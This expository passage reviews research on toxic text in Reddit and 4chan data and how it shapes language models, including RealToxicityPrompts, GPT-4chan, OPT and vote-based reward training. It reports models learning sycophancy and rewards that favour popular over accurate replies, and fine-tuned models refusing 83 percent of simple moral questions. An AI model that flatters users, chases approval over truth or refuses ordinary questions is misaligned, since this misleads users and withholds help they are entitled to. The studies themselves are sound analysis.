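The largest study is *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* by Almerekhi, Kwak and Jansen (2022). They first had crowdworkers use Perspective's definition of toxicity to label about 10,000 comments from r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer subreddit. Three workers judged each comment, with a link to the thread for context, and decided for themselves whether a toxic comment was slightly or highly toxic. The workers marked 11.0 percent of the comments as slightly toxic and 2.8 percent as highly toxic.

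The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from Google, to predict these labels, and ran it on 2.2 billion comments from 2005 to 2020. It classified 17.6 percent of the comments as toxic (11.5 percent slightly and 6.1 percent highly). Among posts that opened a discussion, it classified 9.3 percent as toxic.

The classifier was right on 91 percent of the test comments, but a program that called every comment nontoxic would have been right on about 87 percent. Its precision averaged 0.79 across the three categories, so roughly one in five of its labels was wrong when each category counts equally. It agreed with crowdworkers on 94 percent of 1,000 comments from other large subreddits. But it found highly toxic comments more than twice as often in the full collection as the workers had in r/AskReddit. Other subreddits may be more hostile, or the classifier may label too many comments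 highly toxic.

The choice of users also affects the result. Almerekhi and colleagues wanted to follow people across communities, so they included only those who had commented in at least two of the 100 largest subreddits. This left 18 percent of the commenters in those subreddits, who averaged almost 2,500 comments each, about twenty times the average in Blumer and Kleinberg's random sample. The 17.6 percent figure therefore mostly describes heavy users, although they also write much of what ends up in a corpus.

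According to the study's abstract, 13.28 percent of users publish toxic comments, but the researchers do not explain how they obtained this number. It can't be the share of people who ever posted a toxic comment, because the paper's breakdown shows that toxic comments made up more than 1 percent of nearly every commenter's output, and more than 22 percent for about a quarter of commenters.

The abstract also states that 81.67 percent of commenters change their toxicity across communities, and interprets this as adaptation to local norms. However, the researchers put each person's comments in order of time and counted every switch between toxic and nontoxic comments, including switches within a single subreddit. Someone who wrote 2,500 comments, of which a random 17.6 percent were toxic, would switch about 700 times without adapting to anything. The 81.67 percent figure does show that few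 people are hostile all the time. To show adaptation, the researchers would have had to test whether each person's rate of toxic comments differed between subreddits by more than chance would produce.

Hanley and Durumeric arrived at a far lower estimate. They collected 1.6 billion English comments, excluding adult-only subreddits, and counted a comment as toxic only if it scored above 0.80 on Perspective's scale for severe toxicity. 1.26 percent did. They chose this strict rule to avoid false alarms, knowing it would miss many toxic comments. *The Constant in HATE* gives an idea of how many a strict rule can miss. Native speakers labeled comments in several languages, and Perspective's ordinary toxicity score, with a cut-off of 0.75, identified only 8 percent of the comments they had called toxic.

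*Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard 4chan dataset, which contains 134.5 million posts written on /pol/ between June 2016 and November 2019, with their Perspective scores. More than a third of the posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and more than a quarter did for severe toxicity.

| Text | How the researchers identified toxicity | Share toxic |
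|---|---|---|
| Comments by users of several large subreddits (Almerekhi and colleagues) | BERT, slightly or highly toxic | 17.6% |
| Comments from r/AskReddit (Almerekhi and colleagues) | Crowdworkers, slightly or highly toxic | 13.8% |
| Comments in several languages (Tufa and colleagues) | Native speakers, broad definition | 12.6% |
| English comments outside adult-only subreddits (Hanley and Durumeric) | Perspective, severe toxicity above 0.80 | 1.26% |
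| Posts from 4chan's /pol/ (Papasavva and colleagues) | Perspective, toxicity above 0.5 | More than a third |

The estimates for Reddit differ by a factor of 14, mostly because the researchers drew the line between toxic and nontoxic in different places. People who applied a broad definition called about one comment in eight toxic. The figure for /pol/ uses a different scale or cut-off from any of the Reddit figures, and Jigsaw changed Perspective between the studies, so the percentages don't give a reliable ratio between the two sites. Still, /pol/ almost certainly contains a much larger share of hostile text than Reddit as a whole.

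### Why Reddit is not one source

An average for all of Reddit hides large differences between communities. Hanley and Durumeric found that each subreddit had its own stable level of toxicity. Toxicity also varied with the subject of discussion within a subreddit, where comments under links to unreliable news sites were on average 32 percent more likely to be toxic than comments under links to reliable ones. The absolute increase was small, about a third of a percentage point.

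Tufa and colleagues compared 80 topics across 481 communities and found the most toxicity in politics and world news. Travel and history also ranked unexpectedly high, which the method may partly explain. To catch as many toxic comments as possible, the researchers flagged any comment containing a word from a combined list of offensive and negative words. Native speakers judged only 17 percent of the flagged comments in the test to be toxic. A calm discussion of a massacre could easily contain such a word, so the ranking is less convincing for history than for politics, which other studies have also found to be hostile.

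Communities also differ in what an insult means. On r/RoastMe, people post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to mock them. A toxicity classifier scores this mockery much as it would score an attack on an unwilling target. A model trained on the comments alone would not learn that the people in the photographs had invited the mockery.

In the Reddit comments collected by Almerekhi and colleagues, r/politics had 60 million comments, almost a hundred times as many as r/AskHistorians. A developer who samples comments at random will therefore get far more political argument than history. One who selects academic subreddits, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3's flashcards, will get a very different mixture of subjects and probably much less hostility, although both developers could accurately list "Reddit" as their source.

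## How models pick up hostile language

A base model learns to predict replies from the messages before them, so it can learn insults from hostile threads, along with the situations in which people use them.

Training pushes a model to learn when hostility is likely. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 replies. Of the 800 that follow a calm message, 40 (5 percent) are hostile. Of the 200 that follow an insult, 80 (40 percent) are hostile. Overall, 12 percent of replies are hostile. Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If we count only whether each reply is hostile, a model that always predicts a 12 percent chance of hostility has an average penalty of 0.37. A model that predicts 5 percent after calm messages and 40 percent after insults has a lower average penalty, 0.29.

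Real text contains many more cues, such as the topic, the slang of a particular subreddit and the punctuation. The same base model may write politely in one conversation and abusively in another. It will also sometimes produce an insult after a harmless opening, because people sometimes respond that way.

### Half a sentence as a test

RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 test by Gehman and colleagues, measures how often language models produce toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, and about 77,000 were not.

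The researchers tested four models, one of them in two settings. For each prompt, a model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 was toxic.

| Model | Training text | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | About 7,000 books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | Web pages linked from Reddit | 48% | 88% |
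| GPT-3 | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, set to web pages | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, set to Wikipedia | Web pages, books and Wikipedia | 44% | 82% |

Toxic prompts raised the figure for every model. Size made little difference, even though GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested.

The 48 percent for GPT-2 is the share of harmless prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not the share of continuations that were toxic. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with one continuation per prompt, and about 4.2 percent of GPT-2's continuations of harmless prompts were toxic. If every attempt carried that same risk, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts would be 1 − 0.958²⁵,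 or about 66 percent. The observed 48 percent is lower, as we would expect if some prompts are much riskier than others. The two teams probably also used different versions of Perspective.

The harmless prompts are not typical of ordinary writing, either. Half of the 100,000 full sentences were toxic, but only 22,000 of their first halves were. At least a third of the harmless prompts must therefore come from sentences that became toxic later, and they may contain subtle cues to what follows. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led every model to produce text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher. Most of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocent-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to end in the middle of a set phrase such as "full of". An opening quotation mark signals that someone is about to speak, and people in news stories and novels often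 say things that the writer would not.

CTRL shows more directly how context matters. Its developers put a source label in front of every training document, so that users could later ask for text in the style of Wikipedia or of web pages. Without a prompt, CTRL's output was clearly less toxic with the Wikipedia label than with the web label. When the prompt was half a sentence from a web page, the two labels gave similar results. This surprised Gehman and colleagues, who described the Wikipedia version as trained on Wikipedia alone. In their appendix, however, they describe CTRL as one model that had also learned from web pages and books. If so, the result is less surprising, because the prompt was a stronger cue than the label.

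Models can learn hostile language from books as well as from forums. GPT-1, which was trained on books, produced toxic text for more of the harmless prompts than any other model tested. The researchers scored 100,000 sentences from those books and rated 9.1 percent of them toxic. The examples they print come from fiction, including a scene in which one character bellows insults at another. The books may not explain the whole difference between GPT-1 and GPT-2, because the prompts came from web pages, which were less familiar to a model trained only on books.

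### The pages behind GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues also examined GPT-2's training corpus. They found that 4.3 percent of its documents were toxic, compared with 2.1 percent in OpenWebText, even though only OpenAI had excluded links posted in certain sexually explicit and offensive subreddits. Neither figure is comparable with the 9.1 percent for books, because a long document can contain a toxic sentence and still get a low toxicity score.

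The researchers did not explain the difference. The two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29 percent of their documents, so the comparison does not show whether the blocklist worked. Blocking subreddits also leaves a gap, because a page shared on both a blocked subreddit and an ordinary one could still enter the corpus through the ordinary one.

At least 2.3 million documents appeared in both corpora. OpenWebText included web addresses, which OpenAI's copy did not, so the researchers could trace where Reddit users had shared these documents. Users had shared at least 63,000 of them, or almost 3 percent, on subreddits that Reddit had either banned or quarantined (restricted access to). By the researchers' count, GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights.

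Pages shared on such subreddits were more often toxic than other pages. But users of a hostile community may also link to an ordinary newspaper article to attack it, and the training corpus would then contain the article but not the attacks. Less reliable news sites tended to have a larger share of toxic documents (a correlation of −0.35 between reliability and toxic share). At least 12 percent of the shared documents with a reliability rating came from sites of low or mixed reliability.

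### Changing only the text

Finding toxic pages in a corpus does not prove that they made the model toxic. To test whether toxic text has this effect, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. They trained one copy on documents from the least toxic 2 percent of OpenWebText and another on documents from the most toxic end. The test prompts came from other documents.

| Share with at least one toxic text in 25 | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
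|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After non-toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Both copies started from the same model and used the same training settings, so the documents account for the difference between 23 and 77 percent. Perplexity on ordinary web text rose only slightly, from 18.0 for the original to 18.6 after non-toxic documents and 18.5 after toxic ones, so the additional training did not obviously damage the models. But training on non-toxic text did not remove the toxic language GPT-2 had already learned, and more than half of the toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation.

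This experiment is good evidence that hostile text makes a model's language more hostile, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of training on forums. The documents were web pages linked from Reddit, not comments. The researchers also compared two extremes, documents with average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.59, whereas developers train on mixtures. The documents came at the end of training, where they may have had more influence than they would have had earlier. Other researchers have since varied the amount of 4chan text in pretraining, which is a more direct test.

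Perspective both selected the documents and scored the results. The models may therefore have learned some features that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic, as it does with some African American English.

### OPT and its Reddit comments

Zhang and colleagues tested the largest version of OPT, Meta's model trained partly on Reddit comments, on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations for each. Overall, OPT produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. All three models were more likely to produce toxic text when the prompts were more toxic.

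OPT was also better than GPT-3 at recognizing hate speech. The researchers asked both models whether each of a set of English statements was racist or sexist. They measured success with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged statements that are hateful with the share of hateful statements that the model flags.

| Form of the question | GPT-3 | OPT |
|---|---|---|
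| No examples | .628 | .667 |
| One example | .616 | .713 |
| Several examples, answer yes or no | .354 | .759 |
| Several examples, answer yes, no or neither | .672 | .812 |

OPT's largest lead over GPT-3, .759 to .354, probably overstates its advantage. GPT-3 scored much lower in that version of the test than it did without examples, although examples usually help, which suggests that something about the set-up lowered its score. Without examples, OPT led by only about 0.04.

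A model can both produce more toxic text and recognize it better, because both abilities depend on familiarity with hateful text. Zhang and colleagues suspect OPT gained this familiarity from social media discussions.

The results on stereotypes are mixed. CrowS-Pairs measures the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the sentence that expresses a stereotype, so a score of 50 would mean no preference. OPT scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2. OPT did worse in seven of nine categories but better on religion, and the two tied on disability. On StereoSet, a similar test, OPT showed slightly less bias, scoring 59.9 to GPT-3's 60.8.

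In a test of conversational safety where lower scores are safer, OPT scored 0.03 in the safest conversation setting and 0.57 in the one labeled unsafe. A smaller model pretrained only on Reddit did much worse than OPT in the safest setting, scoring 0.30, but somewhat better in the unsafe one, scoring 0.45.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of Reddit. GPT-3 and PaLM also differ from OPT in the rest of their training text and the amount of training, among other things. Zhang and colleagues had to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service, which they suspected added safety controls. PaLM is harder to reconcile with their explanation, because about half of its training corpus was social media and other conversations, yet it was less toxic than OPT. Google may have selected or cleaned its conversations more carefully, or the choice of communities may matter more than the amount of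 text. To isolate Reddit's contribution, researchers would have to train two copies of OPT, one with the Reddit comments and one with an equal amount of other text instead.

### Agreement without insults

A reply can also be offensive because of what it endorses. Baheti, Sap and colleagues studied this in *Just Say No* (2021) using ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit threads written between May and October 2019. Half came from subreddits known for toxicity and half from Reddit in general. The researchers picked 1,000 of the threads at random and the other 1,000 because a classifier had rated the last comment as offensive.

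DialoGPT and GPT-3 each added a reply to every thread. Five crowdworkers then judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward each earlier comment. A comment counted as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five thought so.

In the Reddit threads Baheti and colleagues studied, 42 percent of users' replies to offensive comments agreed with the comment, compared with 13 percent of replies to safe comments. They suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment often don't answer it, so those who do tend to share its view. If so, a model trained on these threads learns from the approving replies, but its training data has no record of the readers who disapproved in silence.

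The 42 percent may be too high for Reddit as a whole. The researchers chose half of the threads for ending in an offensive comment, and a comment that endorses an earlier insult is more likely to look offensive. The crowdworkers often disagreed about what counted as agreement. Still, the researchers found a similar pattern when they applied their own classifiers to 5 million threads, where users were about three times as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

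DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones. DialoGPT probably learned this from its Reddit training data. GPT-3 had no separate dialogue data, but the researchers' prompt introduced each thread as "a conversation thread between multiple people on Reddit". This cues a model that continues text to write as a Reddit user would.

DialoGPT's developers filtered its training data for offensive phrases, which seems to have reduced profanity without preventing offensive replies. Crowdworkers judged 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive, but only six of these (3.35 percent) contained anything from a list of 378 offensive words and phrases. The share was 40 percent for GPT-3's offensive replies and 66 percent for those of Reddit users.

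Suppose someone in the thread about the roommate writes that people from a certain country are all thieves, and another user answers "Exactly, mine was the same." The answer contains no word that a filter could sensibly ban. The same five words would be friendly below a comment about a roommate who apologized after a calm talk. A word filter treats the answer identically in both places, and so does a toxicity classifier that scores each comment separately. A program can detect the problem only by examining the answer together with the comment it endorses.

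Blocking words while a model writes has a similar weakness. When Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from using any word on a list of profanity and slurs, the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text fell only from 48 to 43 percent.

A model that writes fewer offensive replies may still agree with offensive comments more often. Two annotators judged replies by BlenderBot and DialoGPT to 250 offensive threads, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 14 percent of BlenderBot's replies offensive, compared with 26 percent of DialoGPT's. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment 26 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for DialoGPT. BlenderBot's final training had included conversations meant to show empathy, and it often began its replies with phrases such as "I know right?"

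BlenderBot and DialoGPT differ in size and training, so this comparison alone can't show that politeness was the cause. Baheti and colleagues also ran a more controlled test by training DialoGPT further on selected Reddit replies and using their classifiers to judge its answers to 500 offensive threads. After training on inoffensive replies, the share of answers that were offensive fell from 30 to 16 percent, but the share that agreed with the thread rose from 14 to 18 percent. Training instead on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral reduced offensive answers to 18 percent and agreement to 9 percent.

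### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, released GPT-4chan. Kilcher made it by further training GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three and a half years of posts from a single hostile community, 4chan's politics board /pol/. The model card warns that GPT-4chan is very likely to produce racist, sexist, antisemitic and other offensive text.

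Kilcher then used the model to run bots on /pol/. According to a critical account in The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, the bots posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning this. Hugging Face, the website that hosted the model, restricted access to the model and then removed it, after more than 1,400 downloads.

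GPT-4chan can fairly be compared with GPT-J, its base model, but the model card gives no toxicity rate for either. In *Decision to Post*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by the user KCramer, one critic described prompting GPT-4chan four times with harmless tweets. Three of the four outputs were hostile or bizarre. In one case, the model turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Such an output expresses a prejudiced belief as well as hostile language, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

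Kilcher pointed out that GPT-4chan did better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient explains why this is weak evidence of truthfulness. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong answers are popular errors, and models that have learned those errors do worse than random guessing. GPT-4chan also did worse than guessing, but by less. Training on almost any unrelated text could raise the score if it made the model's choices more random. In the version where models write their own answers, an irrelevant reply counts as truthful because it doesn't state anything false.

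The model card also suggests using GPT-4chan to detect toxic text. For a text x, one can compare the probabilities that the two models assign to it:

score(x) = log p(x | GPT-4chan) − log p(x | GPT-J)

A high score means the text is more typical of /pol/ than of the general text GPT-J learned from. Kilcher calls the early results promising. The method relies on familiarity with hostile text, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a reason OPT is good at detecting hate speech.

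### Newer models

Recent studies find the same dependence on context in newer models. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared base models with versions post-trained as assistants. They took their prompts from DecodingTrust, a test collection that draws on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
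| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These percentages are probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, as in the original test. The paper calls them average toxicity scores, but some are higher than the average maximum score it gives for the same model, which is impossible for an average. In these results, post-training made a large difference after harmless prompts and a much smaller one after toxic prompts. The figures can't be used to tell whether these base models are less toxic than GPT-2, because the prompts and the version of Perspective differ.

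Assistants also give toxic responses to prompts without slurs. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four small assistants from the Llama and Qwen families on ToxiGen, a collection of prejudiced statements in outwardly polite language. Between 34 and 40 percent of their responses were toxic. The researchers chose these prompts as a stress test, so the rate in everyday use would be far lower.

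Further training can bring hostile language back. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested open assistants with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that developers had trained further to solve problems step by step. On about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the original assistants averaged an expected toxicity of 17.7 percent, based on Perspective's scores. Versions trained to imitate written-out reasoning averaged 41.9 percent, and an explicit instruction to avoid toxic content lowered this only to 40.9 percent.

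Examples of mathematical and similar reasoning are unlikely to teach a model insults, so the models probably learned the hostile language in pretraining, and the new training weakened the habits that suppressed it. But the same models also became worse in other ways, such as refusing to answer 83 percent of simple moral questions, so part of the increase in hostile language may reflect general damage. The training method also mattered, since models that learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers reached only 20.3 percent, close to the original assistants.

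These studies cover small open models, and comparable figures for the leading commercial assistants are scarce. Kini and colleagues checked developers' technical reports to see which risks the developers had tested. They found evaluations of safety and bias for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but none of toxicity.

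## What upvotes teach a model

Developers have used forum votes in three ways. The simplest is to set a quality threshold, such as the minimum score of 3 in WebText and Dolma. The second is to form preference pairs, in which the higher-voted of two replies to the same message counts as the better one. The third is to train a reward model to predict votes, and then train a second model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

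A minimum vote threshold affects only which text a model learns to imitate. When votes are used as a reward, the model generates its own replies and learns from their scores, so it can learn anything that tends to earn approval, whether or not it improves the answer.

### What a vote records

Reddit asks users to vote on whether a comment contributes to the conversation and fits the community's topic. As Blumer and Kleinberg note, nobody enforces this, and users sometimes vote on whether they agree. Every comment starts at a score of 1, so a score of 3 can mean that only two readers approved. Reddit publishes only the total, slightly altered to prevent manipulation.

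Researchers at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from Reddit votes. In its documentation, they describe two further influences on a comment's score. Comments posted early tend to score higher because more people see them. A high score also makes further upvotes more likely, because scores are public.

Suppose someone suggested the small fridge within five minutes of the complaint about the roommate, and that comment now has a score of 30, while the long account of a calm talk, posted the next morning, has 12. Readers may have found the fridge more useful or funnier, or most of them may have left before the second comment appeared. The scores would be the same in each case. On a political subreddit, some voters might also be rewarding a commenter for taking the community's side.

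None of these reasons makes a comment true or good. Votes can correlate with accuracy in some places, such as r/AskHistorians, where moderators are strict and readers expect citations. But if readers had upvoted the suggestion to put laxatives in the leftovers because it made them laugh, a reward model would learn to score such suggestions highly.

### Votes as preference pairs

To learn from pairs, a reward model gives each reply a number, r. The probability that reply A beats reply B is then a logistic function of the difference between their numbers:

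p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A's number is higher by 2, it is 88 percent, and if it is lower by 2, it is 12 percent. As in pretraining, the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With a difference of 2, the penalty is 0.13 if the winner had the higher number and 2.13 if the loser did. Since only the difference counts, the model learns that one reply did better than another, which can be true even when both are terrible.

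Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this use of votes in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), with 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from a hand-picked list of subreddits. For Reddit, they paired conversations that differed only in the last comment and ranked the one whose last comment had more upvotes higher. For Stack Exchange, they scored answers on a logarithmic scale of upvotes and added a point if the asker had accepted the answer, so an accepted answer with 7 upvotes scored the same as an unaccepted one with 15.

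The researchers wanted to train a reward model on cheap public data, such as votes, so that it would later need fewer expensive human comparisons. After training on a mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia data, models with more than about a billion parameters learned more from 500 new comparisons than models without this training, on tasks such as judging summaries and answering ethics questions. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 comparisons.

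The models did better when they learned to match the winning comment with the label "good" and the losing one with "bad", rather than learning which comment beat which. This raised accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points after 500 later comparisons and 2 points after 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a detailed ranking learned from votes often conflicts with the ranking a developer wants, so the model first has to unlearn it. They found the same pattern in an experiment with arbitrary symbols, where learning a first ranking that differed enough from the second was worse than learning no first ranking. Votes apparently gave the models a useful rough sense of which replies were better, but the finer order was less helpful.

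The Stanford dataset, last updated in 2023, is meant to correct for the advantage of posting early. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, and counts a comment as preferred only if it scored higher despite being posted later. The fridge comment scored 30 but was posted before the calm-talk comment, so the two would not form a pair. If the calm-talk comment had reached 40, it would count as preferred. The rule does not correct for readers who follow earlier votes, and according to the documentation, the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual.

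A model trained on this dataset picked the preferred comment 72 to 73 percent of the time overall, with accuracy ranging from 65 to 80 percent across subreddits. According to the documentation, a model trained on one subject, such as cooking, would do poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars.

Comparisons between model-written answers have largely replaced votes in this role. InstructGPT's reward model learned from such comparisons, and Anthropic released 91,000 of them in its HH-RLHF dataset. Labelers can follow written instructions about what to prefer, and they don't see how others voted. More recent collections are much larger. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one with 40 million pairs, which people and AI systems curated together. They blame the weak performance of open reward models mainly on preference data that is too narrow, labeled by machines or poorly checked.

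### How well text predicts votes

A reward model based on votes is limited by how well it captures what voters value, which differs between communities. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VASTU* on 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half with scores in the top 5 percent of their subreddit and half from the bottom 70 percent. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group. Guessing gives 0.5.

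| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ranking comments by how nontoxic they are | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, best prompt | 0.57 |
| DialogRPT, an older model trained on Reddit votes | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, given the community's description and the parent comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on the task and given the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a small model trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |

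The first result means that highly voted comments were, if anything, slightly more toxic than the others, so a developer who selects comments by votes can't expect this to also remove hostile text.

With a plain prompt, the large models missed more than 80 percent of the highly voted comments. In the errors the researchers examined, GPT-4o often rejected short, witty or mildly profane comments as low-effort, and missed in-jokes on gaming subreddits. On r/AskHistorians, it overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

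The 80 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem. The plain prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5 percent of its community, and a model that took this literally would say no to most comments, although half of those in the test qualified. The prompted models also answered only yes or no, and a high AUROC is harder to get with such answers than with graded scores. The comments date from 2016 and 2017. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, so newer models may do better.

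ModernBERT scored slightly higher when trained on each subreddit separately (0.74) than when trained on all 15 together (0.73). But each separate model had at most 4,000 training comments, while the combined one had about 60,000, so a subreddit's own votes must be more informative per comment. Even an ideal model could not reach 1.0 from the text alone, because a comment's votes also depend on when it was posted and who was online.

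### Votes as a reward

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used Reddit votes to train models to write. They wanted to teach models to "read the room", for example by recognizing when a joke is appropriate. Their data consisted of about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities.

They labeled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40 percent of its parent's. If the fridge comment has 30 points, a reply needs 12, so a reply with 9 is not rewarding. If the fridge comment had 20 points, a reply would need only 8, and the same reply would count as rewarding. This corrects for audience size, but it is a rough measure. Comments start at 1 point, so a reply that nobody voted on would count as rewarding under any parent with a score of 1 or 2, unless the researchers excluded such cases, which they don't mention doing.

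The reward model was a billion-parameter version of Llama. It received the post, the parent comment, competing replies and the comment it was scoring, but no subreddit name, author or time of posting. It was right 70.8 percent of the time on comments held back from training. It learned to reward one short, confident comment that offered no evidence: "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning."

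Scott and Roberts then used the reward model's scores to train six other models, with a penalty if a model moved too far from its original version. They trained one copy of each model on UltraChat, a curated set of ordinary chatbot conversations, and another on Reddit conversations. Both copies learned from the scores of their own replies, so the second copy learned by responding to Reddit text rather than by imitating it.

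The table shows how many models improved on each test, with Falcon 7B's scores as an example. Of the six models, Falcon 7B is the largest that isn't related to the reward model.

| Test | Improved with clean chat | Improved with Reddit | Falcon 7B before | After clean chat | After Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 |
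| Stereotypes (lower is better) | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | −0.123 | −0.268 | −0.221 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.210 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.623 |

The gains are less impressive than the counts suggest. Half of the texts in the humor benchmark are jokes, so if its scores are accuracies, even the best result, 0.535, is barely better than guessing. The stereotype test, CrowS-Pairs, is scored so that a model with no preference should get about zero instead of the usual 50. Five of the six models were already below zero, so a lower score may mean a stronger preference in the other direction rather than less bias. Racial bias did not improve with clean chat, which the researchers attribute to the reward model. Sycophancy, affirming a user's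 beliefs whether or not they are correct, fell in most models with clean chat, but the change was not statistically significant.

With clean chat, the vote-based reward made five of the six models less toxic, so rewarding popularity does not necessarily make a model more toxic. With Reddit conversations, toxicity rose in both Falcon models and in Llama but fell in the three Pythia models. The hostile context that made the earlier models more toxic may have contributed to the increases here too, although the researchers did not test this directly.

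The most worrying result is that, with clean chat, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, even though none received any Reddit text in this training. The votes could influence them only through the reward, so the models can't have gotten worse by copying false statements from Reddit comments. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself favors popular replies over accurate ones.

According to the abstract, factuality fell in every condition, but the paper's results are more mixed. MMLU scores fell in all twelve cases, mostly by a point or less. On TruthfulQA, however, the three Pythia models improved after training on Reddit conversations. Two of them, one about 14 times as large as the other, ended with almost identical scores of −5.435 and −5.436, so the improvement looks more like a side effect of the training than a gain in knowledge.

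The evidence against votes would be stronger if the researchers had also trained a copy on clean chat with a reward from a different source, such as human labelers. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that any reward would have lowered the TruthfulQA scores. The researchers argue that the training did not simply damage the models, because MMLU scores barely changed. But the Pythia models answered only 20 to 25 percent of MMLU's four-option questions correctly to begin with, which is no better than guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. The argument is more convincing for Falcon 7B, whose MMLU score fell by one point while its TruthfulQA score worsened sharply.

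The researchers also tested a reward model that was given the subreddit's name and the time of posting. It predicted votes better but gave worse results when used to train Falcon 1B. Falcon's toxicity had fallen from 0.058 to 0.041 with the original reward model, but rose to 0.100 with the new one. Its sycophancy also rose, from 0.482 to 0.593. A reward model given the subreddit and time can predict a comment's score while relying less on its text. Pythia 1B's toxicity and sycophancy did not worsen in the same way, so the evidence comes mainly from one small model.

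### Training on popular posts

Developers who select text by popularity also risk teaching a model the style of posts that spread widely. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with posts from Twitter, now X. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the supposed mental effects of too much trivial online content.

The researchers made two sets of posts with 1.22 million tokens each. The "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with none. Unlike Reddit's vote score, this measure counts angry replies as popularity. The researchers trained copies of four assistants on each set, then gave every copy the same short training in following instructions.

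They examined Llama 3 8B in most detail, and later added copies trained on random tweets and on ordinary web pages.

| Llama 3 8B | Original | Short popular posts | Long ignored posts | Random posts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with written reasoning | 77.2 | 57.2 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 71.0 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 90.3 |
| Risk from harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 88.8 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
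| Psychopathy (lower is better) | 2.2 | 75.7 | 39.7 | – | – |
| Narcissism (lower is better) | 33.5 | 47.0 | 21.9 | – | – |
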